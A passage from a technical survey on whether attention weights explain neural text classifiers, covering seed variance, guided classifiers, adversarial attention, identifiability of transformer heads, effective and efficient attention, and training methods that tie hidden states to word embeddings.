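Wiegreffe and Pinter present the seed results only as plots. Their adversary with $\lambda = 0$ offers a rough numerical substitute, since its training loss did not reward changes in attention. The average JSD between its attention and the base model's stayed below 0.1 on all four datasets. But it was trained to match the base model's predictions, so attention may differ more between independently trained models.

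The same variation can also count against attention. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk by one author from each side of the debate, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) noted that high seed variance together with small differences in prediction does not support attention as a faithful explanation. This counts against a heat map as a general account of how such networks work, but is little evidence of whether the map fits the one network it came from.

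Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied this variation in more detail, using Jain and Wallace's code and most of the same datasets. They trained ten models per dataset and found that, on average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation for LSTMs of 1.1 points on SST and 1.4 on Diabetes. As in the eight-seed experiment, attention was among the most stable on SST and the least stable on Diabetes. Their use of KL divergence may exaggerate the gap between the two datasets, because the Diabetes records are much longer, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found the same contrast with JSD.

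Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in gradient-based explanations and in LIME, which alters a text repeatedly and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. If attention, gradients and LIME all give explanations that vary across seeds, either the networks use different words or all three methods are noisy, and the experiment can't show which.

It is uncertain whether attention on SST is stable across seeds. *SEAT* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of attention, compared ordinary attention across seeds on several test samples and found a heavy tail of large JSDs on SST, which it interpreted as instability. Both results could be right if most sentences keep similar weights and a minority change a lot. An average over the dataset would hide that minority, so a seed baseline is most useful when researchers compute it for each text, alongside the adversary's JSD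 for the same text.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) extends the seed comparison to small GPT-type language models. Each layer of these models has several attention heads with their own weights, and the third head in one model need not correspond to the third in another. The researchers therefore matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of a retrained model. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads were less stable on longer prompts and considerably more stable when the models were trained with weight decay, which discourages large parameters. Choosing the best match out of eight candidates favours high similarity, so the lower scores in the middle layers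 reflect real differences between runs.

### The guided classifier

The third control tests whether the weights are useful to a model that can't see context. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, and forced this guided classifier to average the results with weights from elsewhere:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \gamma_t \tanh(W e_t + c)\Big)$$

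Here $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$ and $\gamma_t$ is its guide weight. The classifier learns $W$, $c$ and $\theta$, but the guide weights stay fixed during training and testing. The classifier receives a clear signal if the guide weights concentrate on words like "terrible", but almost none if they concentrate on "was", because the embedding of "was" is the same in every review.

The table shows F1 for each source of weights. The adversary uses $\lambda = 0.001$. The first row gives the F1 of a classifier that labels every text positive, calculated from the class sizes.

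| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every text called positive | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word classifier does better with the base model's weights than with weights it learns itself, on all four datasets. With the base model's weights, it also outperforms the BiLSTM with uniform weights, by 0.753 to 0.706 on Diabetes but by only 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights contain some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model. They also argue that truly alternative weights should guide the classifier equally well. The adversary's weights do far worse than uniform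 ones on SST and IMDB, and on SST they score lower than calling every sentence positive.

Anemia is the exception: the adversary scored 0.932 and the base model 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that positive cases dominate this dataset and tend to contain a few telling words, which an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the base model's, with an average JSD of about 0.58, versus more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

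A rough calculation suggests that even this small difference matters. Suppose an adversary leaves a fraction of its weight distributed as in the base model and moves the rest to words the base model ignored. A JSD of 0.576 then means that it left about 6% in place. In an anemia record of 2,188 tokens, uniform weights would give five informative words only 0.2% between them, so 6% on those words is still a strong signal. On Diabetes, a JSD of 0.646 corresponds to about 2%, again several times the uniform share of five words, and there the adversary's weights also beat uniform ones. In a 19-word SST sentence, a JSD of 0.623 leaves about 3%, whereas uniform weights would give a single informative word 5%. Record length may thus explain the exception as much as class balance does. A simple check would be to guide the classifier with the anemia adversary for $\lambda = 0.002$, which has a JSD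 of 0.666.

### Informative words and the model's own evidence

A good score in the guided classifier shows that the weights pick out informative words, but not that the base model relied on those words. Weights taken from a dictionary of sentiment words would probably score well too, even though they didn't come from a network and so can't reflect how any network reached its predictions.

On IMDB reviews, the base model's attention weights are excellent guides, yet Jain and Wallace found that the BiLSTM's own output often barely changes when those weights change. Both can be true if the network learned to attend to informative words and its encoder also spread information from those words across the other hidden states.

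Weights can also fail the test even when they describe their own model accurately. In Amini and Kosseim's artificial reviews, which each contain a single sentiment word, the BiLSTM adversary attended to a neighbouring word, "something", to which its encoder had carried the sentiment. Those weights locate the hidden states that supplied the evidence, but a classifier guided by them would receive little except the word "something" and would have little basis for a prediction. The adversary's loss also rewards it for avoiding the words that the base model weights most heavily. If those are the informative words, the adversary's weights guide the classifier poorly because of how Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it, so the poor guidance is weak evidence that the weights misrepresent the adversary.

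In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter recommended a narrower use of both tools, with guides for judging the correlation between words and output and adversaries for investigating whether an explanation is exclusive.

Even the correlation may be less direct than it seems, because the weights themselves can reveal the label. The BiLSTM processes the whole text before the weights are computed. In an extreme case, the model could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and a later classifier could learn this code without using the words' meanings. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. They added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review and allowed attention only on these and the first five words. The added tokens contain no information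 about the review, but the scoring function had access to all of it. With simple pooling after the attention layer, the trained model encoded the label in its choice of token, putting 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on the other three in negative ones.

This model learned its attention and its classifier together, so it could easily have developed such a code. The base BiLSTM's weights weren't trained for the guided classifier, which makes a shortcut less likely, and the adversary's poor scores on SST and IMDB show that weights computed from the whole text don't automatically reveal the label. For their own models, Bai and colleagues propose training the classifier with random attention weights first, then freezing it. Doing the same with the guided classifier before supplying the base model's weights could settle the question. The classifier couldn't learn a code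 from those weights, so any remaining advantage over uniform weights would have to come from the words the weights select.

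## Transformer heads whose weights cannot be recovered from their output

A two-class classifier turns the context vector into a single number, so many different sets of attention weights can produce the same prediction. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, each attention head outputs a whole vector, and alternative weights have to reproduce every number in it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce this vector exactly.

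### What a self-attention head computes

The recurrent classifier computes one attention distribution per text. A transformer layer computes one for every position in the text, and several heads do so in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head works like this:

1. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices. This gives a query and a key of $d_k$ numbers each, and a value of $d_v$ numbers.
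2. It scores position $j$ for position $i$ by taking the dot product of query $i$ and key $j$ and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$.
3. The softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into $n$ attention weights. The weights for all positions form a matrix $A$ with one row per position.
4. For each position, the head averages the value vectors using that position's row of weights.
5. A learned output matrix expands each average from $d_v$ numbers to the full width of the layer, and the layer adds up the results of all its heads.

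The result is the same if the output matrix expands the value vectors before the head averages them. The head's output is then $AT$, where $T$ is the matrix whose rows are the expanded value vectors. (In the earlier sections, $T$ was the number of tokens, which is $n$ here.) The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a width of 768, and value vectors of 64 numbers.

### The null-space proof

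Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. To see why it often doesn't, take one row $\alpha$ of the matrix $A$ and add a change $\delta$ to it. The new weights form a valid distribution with the same output if

$$\delta T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \delta_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

The first condition, $\delta T = 0$, keeps the output the same. The changes $\delta$ that satisfy it make up the null space of $T$. In BERT, each row of $T$ has 768 numbers, but the output matrix computes them all from only 64, so the rows lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. In general, the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, so the condition gives at most $d_v$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns, and the null space has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions.

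The second condition, that the weights sum to one, adds one equation and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. If negative weights are allowed, alternative weights therefore always exist when a text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens.

That requirement is the third condition, and shrinking $\delta$ is enough to meet it. If $\delta$ satisfies the first two conditions, so does $\lambda\delta$ for any number $\lambda$. No weight becomes negative as long as $\lambda$ stays between zero and

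$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\ \delta_j < 0} \frac{\alpha_j}{|\delta_j|}$$

The softmax gives every token a positive weight, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is also positive. Every $\lambda$ in this range gives a different valid distribution with exactly the same output.

At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, a head's attention weights can vary in at least 447 dimensions without changing its output. For a head with $d_v = 128$ and a text of 8,192 tokens, the minimum is 8,063. In a language model that reads from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this freedom begins at position $d_v + 2$ and grows by one dimension with each further token.

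The argument that a head's weights cannot be recovered from its output can fail when the head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The other weights are then close to zero and can barely fall, so any sizable change has to move weight from that token to others. This preserves the output only if the token's value vector is a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors.

Adding the heads' outputs together creates a different ambiguity. According to *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), a later layer that receives only the sum can't separate the heads' contributions. But this doesn't necessarily let the attention weights vary more without changing the output. In BERT, 12 heads each output 64 numbers, for a total of 768, which is also the width of the layer. Anyone who knows the output matrices can therefore usually calculate each head's output from the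 sum.

### Existence and distance

As in the two-class case, the alternatives may be almost identical to the original weights. Take a head with $d_v = 1$, so that each value vector is a single number, and a text of three tokens with $T = (0, 1, 2)$ and $\alpha = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$. The output is $0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03$. Without changing the output, the weights can move only in the direction $(1, -2, 1)$ or its opposite, until one of them reaches zero at $(0.985, 0, 0.015)$ or $(0.97, 0.03, 0)$. The second is farther from the original, with a JSD of 0.006, and both would produce practically the same heat map as the original.

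With $T = (0, -1, 1)$ and the same weights, the output is 0. The distribution $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ also gives 0, and its JSD from the original is 0.644, close to the maximum. Here the dominant token's value is in the middle of the range, whereas in the first example it is at the edge.

In more dimensions, this range becomes the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the set of all their averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that the hull contains every output a head can produce. A head can move all its attention away from a set of tokens without changing its output only if that output lies in the convex hull of the remaining tokens' value vectors.

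This condition is hard to meet in many dimensions. Suppose a text has 8,192 value vectors of 128 numbers, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each vector has a length of about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$. The components of the other 8,191 vectors along its direction also follow a standard normal distribution, and even the largest rarely exceeds 5. A token with 90% of the attention would then have to keep at least about 74% for the output to stay the same, because no mixture of the others has a large enough component in its direction. So a head can have 8,063 free dimensions and still have a token that dominates in every alternative attention distribution.

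Many trained value vectors resemble each other, so attention can often move between similar tokens with little effect on the output. To find out how much the attention weights could differ, researchers would have to take each text and search for very different weights that produce nearly the same output, as Jain and Wallace did for recurrent classifiers.

### How few tokens are enough

When attention is evenly spread, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees a distant distribution that gives the same output. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) states that any point in the convex hull of a finite set of points in $d$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $d + 1$ of them. The rows of $T$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions, so for any output of the head, some distribution on at most $d_v + 1$ tokens reproduces it. For $d_v = 128$, that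 is at most 129 tokens out of 8,192.

The proof uses the same step that kept the weights non-negative. It starts from the original weights and moves them in a direction that preserves the output and the sum of the weights, stopping when one weight reaches zero. It then drops that token and repeats the step with the others. Such a direction exists while more than $d_v + 1$ tokens have nonzero weight. In the example with $T = (0, 1, 2)$, one step is enough, and both end points use $d_v + 1 = 2$ tokens.

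If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, any distribution on 129 of them has a JSD of at least 0.65 from the original. The theorem therefore guarantees a very different heat map with exactly the same output. But the original map was even and didn't mark any word as important, so the alternative doesn't contradict a claim that one was. If the head concentrates its attention on a few tokens, the theorem doesn't guarantee a different distribution, because the original may already satisfy it.

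Softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, so a real head could only approach such a sparse distribution. The output would then change slightly, though the change could be made arbitrarily small.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each row of $A$ into a component in the null space of $T$ and a component at right angles to it:

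$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} T = 0, \qquad AT = A^{\perp} T$$

The remainder $A^{\perp}$ is the effective attention. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) describes how to compute it. A singular value decomposition of the value matrix gives perpendicular directions that span the null space, and the components along those directions are subtracted from each row of the attention matrix.

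For $T = (0, 1, 2)$ and $\alpha = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the effective attention is $(0, 0.006, 0.012)$. The first token has 98% of the original weight, but its value is zero, so it contributes nothing to the output. The effective weights don't sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may contain useful information.

"On Identifiability in Transformers" compared effective and ordinary attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, as the proof predicts, and the correlation between them fell as passages got longer. They differed most on the separator token that BERT places at the end of each text segment. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that this token attracts a large share of the attention in BERT's middle layers, and had proposed that attending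 to it is a way of doing nothing. The peak on the separator disappeared in the effective attention, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers.

*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points out that attention weights must sum to one, so a head can output almost nothing only if the value vectors it attends to are close to zero. If the separator token's value vector is short, attention on it has little effect, so a head can output almost nothing by putting most of its weight there.

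Brunner and colleagues also looked at one head in BERT's fourth layer, using a passage about the children of military families. Most of the ordinary attention was on the separator, on the classification token at the start of the input, or near the diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves and their neighbours. In the effective attention, the strongest link away from the diagonal was between the verb "make" and the word "them", 48 positions away. "Them" refers to the same children as the object of "make". The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from one example.

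A low effective weight is weak evidence that a token contributed little. Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives the head's output, so it tends to spread weight across many tokens. If a head puts all its attention on one token, that token supplies the entire output, but its effective weight, averaged over all possible choices of the token, is only the rank of $T$ divided by $n$. This average is 0.5 for 128 tokens with $d_v = 64$, and 0.016 for 8,192 tokens with $d_v = 128$.

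Effective attention also changes when the same constant is added to every value. Adding 1 to each value in the example gives $T = (1, 2, 3)$. This raises the head's output by 1 whatever the weights are, so the weights' influence on the output is unchanged. But the effective attention becomes $(0.07, 0.15, 0.22)$, and the token with 98% of the original weight now has a small positive effective weight instead of zero.

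Sun and Marasović tested the idea on five language tasks, using a version of BERT that they fine-tuned for each. They used an image classifier to sort attention matrices by visual pattern. Vertical stripes mostly indicate attention to the special tokens, and blocks indicate attention within one of two sentences. The table shows the percentage of matrices with each pattern.

| Dataset | Task | Stripes, ordinary | Stripes, effective | Blocks, ordinary | Blocks, effective |
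|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |

In every task except SST-2, the separator token no longer dominated attention in the last layer, and nouns, pronouns and verbs received more weight. Attention to the classification token hardly changed, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example.

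Some of these changes are larger than the theory allows. Brunner and colleagues report that the MRPC development examples are 26 to 92 tokens long, with an average of 58. A text of 64 tokens or fewer normally has no null space in BERT, so for many of these examples the two kinds of attention should be identical. Yet stripes became less than half as common. This may be because Sun and Marasović padded short inputs with blank positions to reach their maximum of 128 tokens. The projection could then have moved weight onto blanks that the model ignores. The image classifier had also learned from ordinary attention matrices, which contain no negative weights, so its labels for effective attention are less certain.

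The finding about the separator has better support because a simpler method leads to the same conclusion. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), whose results Sun and Marasović report, multiplied each attention weight by its value vector and measured the length of the resulting vector. This method needs no null space and keeps each token's contribution separate. It showed small contributions from the separator, punctuation and the classification token. Effective attention gave conflicting results for the classification token.

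### Which weights the queries and keys can produce

The null-space proof treats the entries of $A$ as free to vary, but a head has to compute them from its queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, argue that this constraint rules out many of the alternative weights.

The scores for all pairs of positions form an $n \times n$ matrix, the product of a query matrix and a key matrix with $d_k$ columns each, so its rank is at most $d_k$. Taking logarithms of any alternative weights determines the scores that would produce them, except for a constant in each row, which the softmax cancels. For arbitrary weights, the resulting score matrix generally has rank at least $n - 1$, whatever the constants. The head therefore can't produce such weights if $n$ is greater than $d_k + 1$.

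Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, using a single-layer transformer with $d_k = 64$. For each review, they built 1,000 alternatives by adding random combinations of null-space directions to the attention weights, scaled down to keep the weights non-negative. Every alternative required a score matrix of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

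This shows that the null-space proof is incomplete as a claim about what heads can compute, but not that the weights are unique. Low-rank matrices are rare among all matrices, so random sampling would miss them even if many suitable ones existed.

Counting unknowns and equations suggests that they do exist. The queries and keys of a text contain $2nd_k$ numbers. Of these, $d_k^2$ are redundant, because one can transform the queries and make the opposite transformation to the keys without changing any score. (*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the same redundancy in the learned query and key matrices.) Another $d_k$ are redundant because adding the same vector to every key changes all scores in a row equally. Keeping the output the same at every position takes $nd_v$ equations, which leaves

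$$2nd_k - d_k^2 - d_k - nd_v$$

free dimensions. With 128 tokens and $d_k = d_v = 64$, this is 4,032. The null-space argument gives 8,064 for the whole matrix, so the limit on the keys removes about half of the freedom in this case. In general, when $d_k = d_v$ the count is above zero for any text of more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, the same threshold as in the null-space proof.

The count also supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' recommendation to make the keys smaller. With 128 tokens and $d_v = 64$, no free dimensions remain when $d_k$ is 37 or less. If only the query at a single position may change, there are 64 unknowns and 64 equations even at the usual key size, so nearby alternatives usually do not exist.

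They also recommend enlarging the value vectors from 64 numbers to the full width of the layer, 512, and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In principle, this makes the weights identifiable for texts of up to 512 tokens, but on IMDB the null space stayed empty only up to about 380 tokens. They attribute the difference to related words, whose vectors are more likely to be combinations of each other in a long text.

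Neither change made the classifiers worse. On IMDB, the ordinary design had an accuracy of 0.803 with keys of 64 numbers and 0.884 with keys of a single number. The design with larger value vectors scored 0.877 and 0.888, respectively. All ten datasets were classification tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues expect harder tasks to need larger keys. One number per key was enough here, which suggests that these tasks depend little on the attention scores, so we can't tell from the results whether a large language model could undergo the same change without losing accuracy.

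Identifiable weights can still have adversarial alternatives, because identifiability only rules out other weights that give exactly the same output, while the usual test for an adversarial distribution allows a small change in the prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted a direction as part of the null space only if its effect was less than about 0.006% of the largest effect in any direction. A change in the weights with 0.1% of the largest effect would therefore count as identifiable, even if its effect on the prediction were too small to notice.

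### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher modified effective attention to obtain weights that are still a distribution. They added a column of ones to $T$ before computing the null space, so that removing the null-space part preserves the sum of the weights as well as the output. They called the result efficient attention. Brunner and colleagues had mentioned the same projection but decided against it because they found it unclear how to interpret the result.

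Two distributions with the same output and the same $T$ always have the same efficient attention. This part of the argument is correct, since their difference lies in the null space that the projection removes. Adding a constant to every value no longer affects the result either. But anyone who knows $T$ and the head's output can calculate the efficient attention without seeing the weights that the head computed. Efficient attention restates the output as a set of weights, so it can't identify which of the many possible distributions the head used.

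Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative. The example with $T = (0, 1, 2)$ and $\alpha = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ shows that this is false. The null space consists of multiples of $(1, -2, 1)$, and the component of $\alpha$ in this direction is

$$\frac{0.98 - 0.02 + 0.01}{1 + 4 + 1}\,(1, -2, 1) = 0.1617\,(1, -2, 1)$$

Subtracting it gives $(0.818, 0.333, -0.152)$. These numbers sum to one and give the correct output of 0.03, but the third is negative. The published proof starts with two tokens and tries to extend the result one token at a time. It writes the last weight as one minus the others and applies the result for one fewer token to the remaining weights. That result doesn't apply to them because they no longer sum to one.

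The projection leaves perfectly even attention weights unchanged, and nearly even weights do not become negative. The projection can produce negative weights when attention is concentrated on a few tokens, which is when people find heat maps most informative.

Naim and Asher ran three experiments on the kind of recurrent classifier that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, with four of the same datasets. They expect similar results for transformers but did not test any.

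In the first test, they replaced the original weights with efficient ones and compared the predictions, which should in theory be identical. The root-mean-square difference was 0.02 to 0.03, which they attributed to calculation error. That is a large difference for this purpose, at least twice the change in prediction that Jain and Wallace allowed their adversarial weights to cause in classification.

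In the second experiment, which compared a model with trained adversaries, the efficient attention of the two was almost the same. The theory doesn't predict this, because an adversary has its own $T$ and only has to match the model's prediction, not its context vector.

The reported similarity probably comes from the measure. Naim and Asher used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. Their figures suggest that they applied it to the sorted lists of weights, without regard to which word had which weight. The third experiment makes this visible. There they replaced each weight $\alpha_j$ with $1 - \alpha_j$ and compared the efficient attention before and after. A measure that ignores positions should give about $1 - 2/n$:

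| Dataset | Average length | $1 - 2/n$ | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 179 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SST | 19 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Under such a measure, two distributions that differ only in that the weights of "waste" and "was" are swapped have a distance of zero. Any two distributions over $n$ words are at most $2/n$ apart, which is 0.011 for an average IMDB review. The distance between the base model and the adversary was therefore certain to be tiny, however different their heat maps looked.

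Naim and Asher's appendix also reports the L2 distance, which normally compares weights word by word, between the two models' efficient attention. It was 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on SST, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on the newsgroup posts, so the two models' efficient attention differed on this measure. If this is the ordinary Euclidean distance, moving 23% of the attention from one word to another would give a distance of 0.33.

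The third experiment was meant to show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions. The predictions did change, but the weights it used, $1 - \alpha_j$, are not an attention distribution. For a review of 179 words they sum to 178 instead of 1, so the context vector becomes far larger than any the output layer was trained on. The change in predictions therefore doesn't show that two valid distributions with different efficient attention would give different predictions.

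### One text and every text

All of these results concern the weights on a single text. A head's outputs on many texts constrain its weights much more. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studied stacks of single-head softmax attention layers with nothing between them. Konda proved that, except in special cases, the outputs on all possible inputs determine every layer's score matrix, which is the product of its query and key matrices. Outside those cases, two such networks that always give the same output also compute the same attention weights on every text.

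The proof uses inputs whose tokens are almost the same. If all tokens are identical, the attention weights don't matter, and the output reveals the combined effect of the value matrices. Now let a text have two tokens, $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The layer slightly favours one of them, which shifts the average of its outputs by

$$\varepsilon^2\, z\,(m^\top M z)$$

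plus much smaller terms, where $M$ is the score matrix. Varying $m$ and $z$ reveals $M$. The single text that defeated the null-space argument gives one set of equations, while these inputs supply as many as necessary.

Outside the special cases, an exact trained adversary can't exist for this kind of network, because no second network of the same design could match the first on every input and still have different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries were trained only to approximate the base model's predictions on film reviews or hospital records, which is much easier. They also used recurrent encoders, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

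Approximate matches may also be easy to find in deep attention networks. Each layer in Konda's analysis reduces the difference between tokens from $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, so the scores of the first four layers affect the average output at the order of $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^6$, $\varepsilon^{18}$ and $\varepsilon^{54}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fourth layer's effect is around $10^{-54}$, far too small to measure. In the special cases where one layer makes all tokens identical, even perfect measurements wouldn't help, because later layers can have any scores without affecting the output. Inputs with larger differences between tokens should reveal more, but Konda's calculations show that the output can be very weak evidence of the scores even when it determines them in theory.

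Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that a finite number of inputs is enough for stacks of multi-head attention layers, again without the other parts of a transformer. If an observer can see the output of every layer, about $d(2h + 1)$ well-chosen inputs identify the function that almost any such network computes, where $d$ is the width and $h$ the largest number of heads in a layer. For a width of 512 and eight heads, that is 8,705 inputs, none of which has to be longer than 65 tokens. By the null-space argument, 65 tokens is also the greatest length at which the attention weights are unique when value vectors have 64 numbers.

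*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) uses three-token texts to prove that heads in a single layer make distinguishable contributions if their score matrices differ, even though the observer sees only one number at the last token. Heads with the same score matrix always compute the same weights, so the proof merges them into one.

Ordinary training may also favour one of several sets of attention weights that fit a task equally well, and never produce the others. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes an artificial task with two equally good solutions. Each of two heads can attend to a different position, or both heads can attend to both positions and combine the information differently. Trained networks consistently found the first solution.

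## Training models whose predictions depend more on their weights

Training on labels alone lets a recurrent classifier store the same evidence at many positions, so its attention weights can often change without affecting the prediction. Several researchers have altered the training to prevent this. One approach keeps each hidden state close to the word at its position. The state at "was" then contains little evidence about the review, so its per-token logit is near zero. Moving attention there from "waste" pulls the prediction towards 0.5. Moving it to other negative words could still preserve the prediction, but most other attention distributions would change it.

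### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried four changes to the BiLSTM classifier. Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the BiLSTM's hidden state at that position.

- **Concatenation** appends the embedding to the hidden state, giving $[h_t; e_t]$.
- **A residual connection** adds the two vectors, giving $h_t + e_t$.
- **Tying** leaves the network as it is but adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the two vectors:

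$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

- **Masked-word prediction** gives the encoder a second task. It hides 15% of the words at random, and the hidden states at those positions have to predict the missing words.

The number $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Tutek and Šnajder tried values from 1 to 30. They froze the embeddings because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by changing the embeddings instead of the hidden states.

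The table shows the F1 score in percent with the trained weights, and the points lost when uniform weights replace them. All the models use additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: loss | Concatenation: loss | Tying: F1 | Tying: loss | Masked words: F1 | Masked words: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 95.0 | 3.3 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
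| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 91.5 | 76.3 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 87.5 | 22.8 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 21.6 | 19.3 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 89.7 | 35.0 |

On IMDB, replacing the trained weights with uniform ones lowered F1 by 10.0 points in the ordinary model and by 56.2 in the tied model. Tying reduced F1 with the trained weights only from 88.3 to 87.1. On AG News, tying hardly changed the effect of uniform weights, but randomly shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points in the tied model, compared with 3.9 in the ordinary one. A uniform average of a news article still includes all of its topic words, whereas a shuffle can put most of the weight on a word unrelated to the topic.

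Concatenation made little difference except on the newsgroup posts, even though it makes the full embedding available at every position. The residual connection gave similar results. Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between words and hidden states. For frequent words on IMDB, it rose from 2.5 in the ordinary model to 5.0 with the residual connection and 5.2 with tying. The residual connection therefore preserved almost as much information about each word as tying did, but the predictions depended less on the weights than they did with tying. This is probably because the residual connection adds the word's embedding to the hidden state without removing the context. Tying limits how far the state can move from the embedding, which leaves less room for evidence from elsewhere in the text.

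### How much the predictions really changed

The 56.2-point loss in F1 overstates the effect on the model's confidence. If most hidden states are nearly neutral, uniform weights give every review a probability close to 0.5, and a slight offset determines which label they all receive. F1 is 0 if every review is labelled negative and about 66.5 if every review is labelled positive. The tied model's F1 of 30.9 under uniform weights suggests that the offset was negative. With a positive offset, the same loss of evidence might have lowered F1 by only about 20 points.

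The Brier score avoids this problem because it uses the predicted probabilities themselves. In *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability*, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) tested tying on a wider range of recurrent networks. On average, tying lowered F1 under changed attention weights by 0.14 and raised the Brier score by 0.07. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so the average effect is moderate.

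The per-token probabilities support the same conclusion. With tying, their average fell from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST, from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News and from 0.625 to 0.533 on IMDB. In a plot of one SST sentence, the probabilities for neutral words moved close to 0.5, and only a few words gave a confident prediction on their own.

Tutek and Šnajder also trained adversaries to imitate an ordinary model and one trained with masked-word prediction. The same change in attention came with a larger change in predictions for the masked-word model, except at one outlying point on the diabetes records, a dataset on which even the ordinary model's predictions depended heavily on the weights. This is weaker evidence than the per-token probabilities, because a model that is harder to imitate would also produce larger differences in prediction.

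Tying seems to work less well in deeper networks. On IMDB, uniform attention weights lowered the tied model's score by 56.2 points with one LSTM layer, 51.2 with two and 7.6 with three. Tutek and Šnajder reused the settings from the one-layer models, so a stronger penalty might restore the effect.

Tutek checked whether the new heat maps were also more plausible by measuring how much attention went to words on a list of about 6,800 positive and negative words. In ordinary models, listed words received about 25% of the attention on SST and 26% on IMDB. With tying, they received about 38% and 46%. Tying suits sentiment analysis, where single words often reveal the label. A state kept close to the embedding of "good" has less room to record that the previous word was "not", so the penalty could do more harm on tasks that depend on combinations of words.

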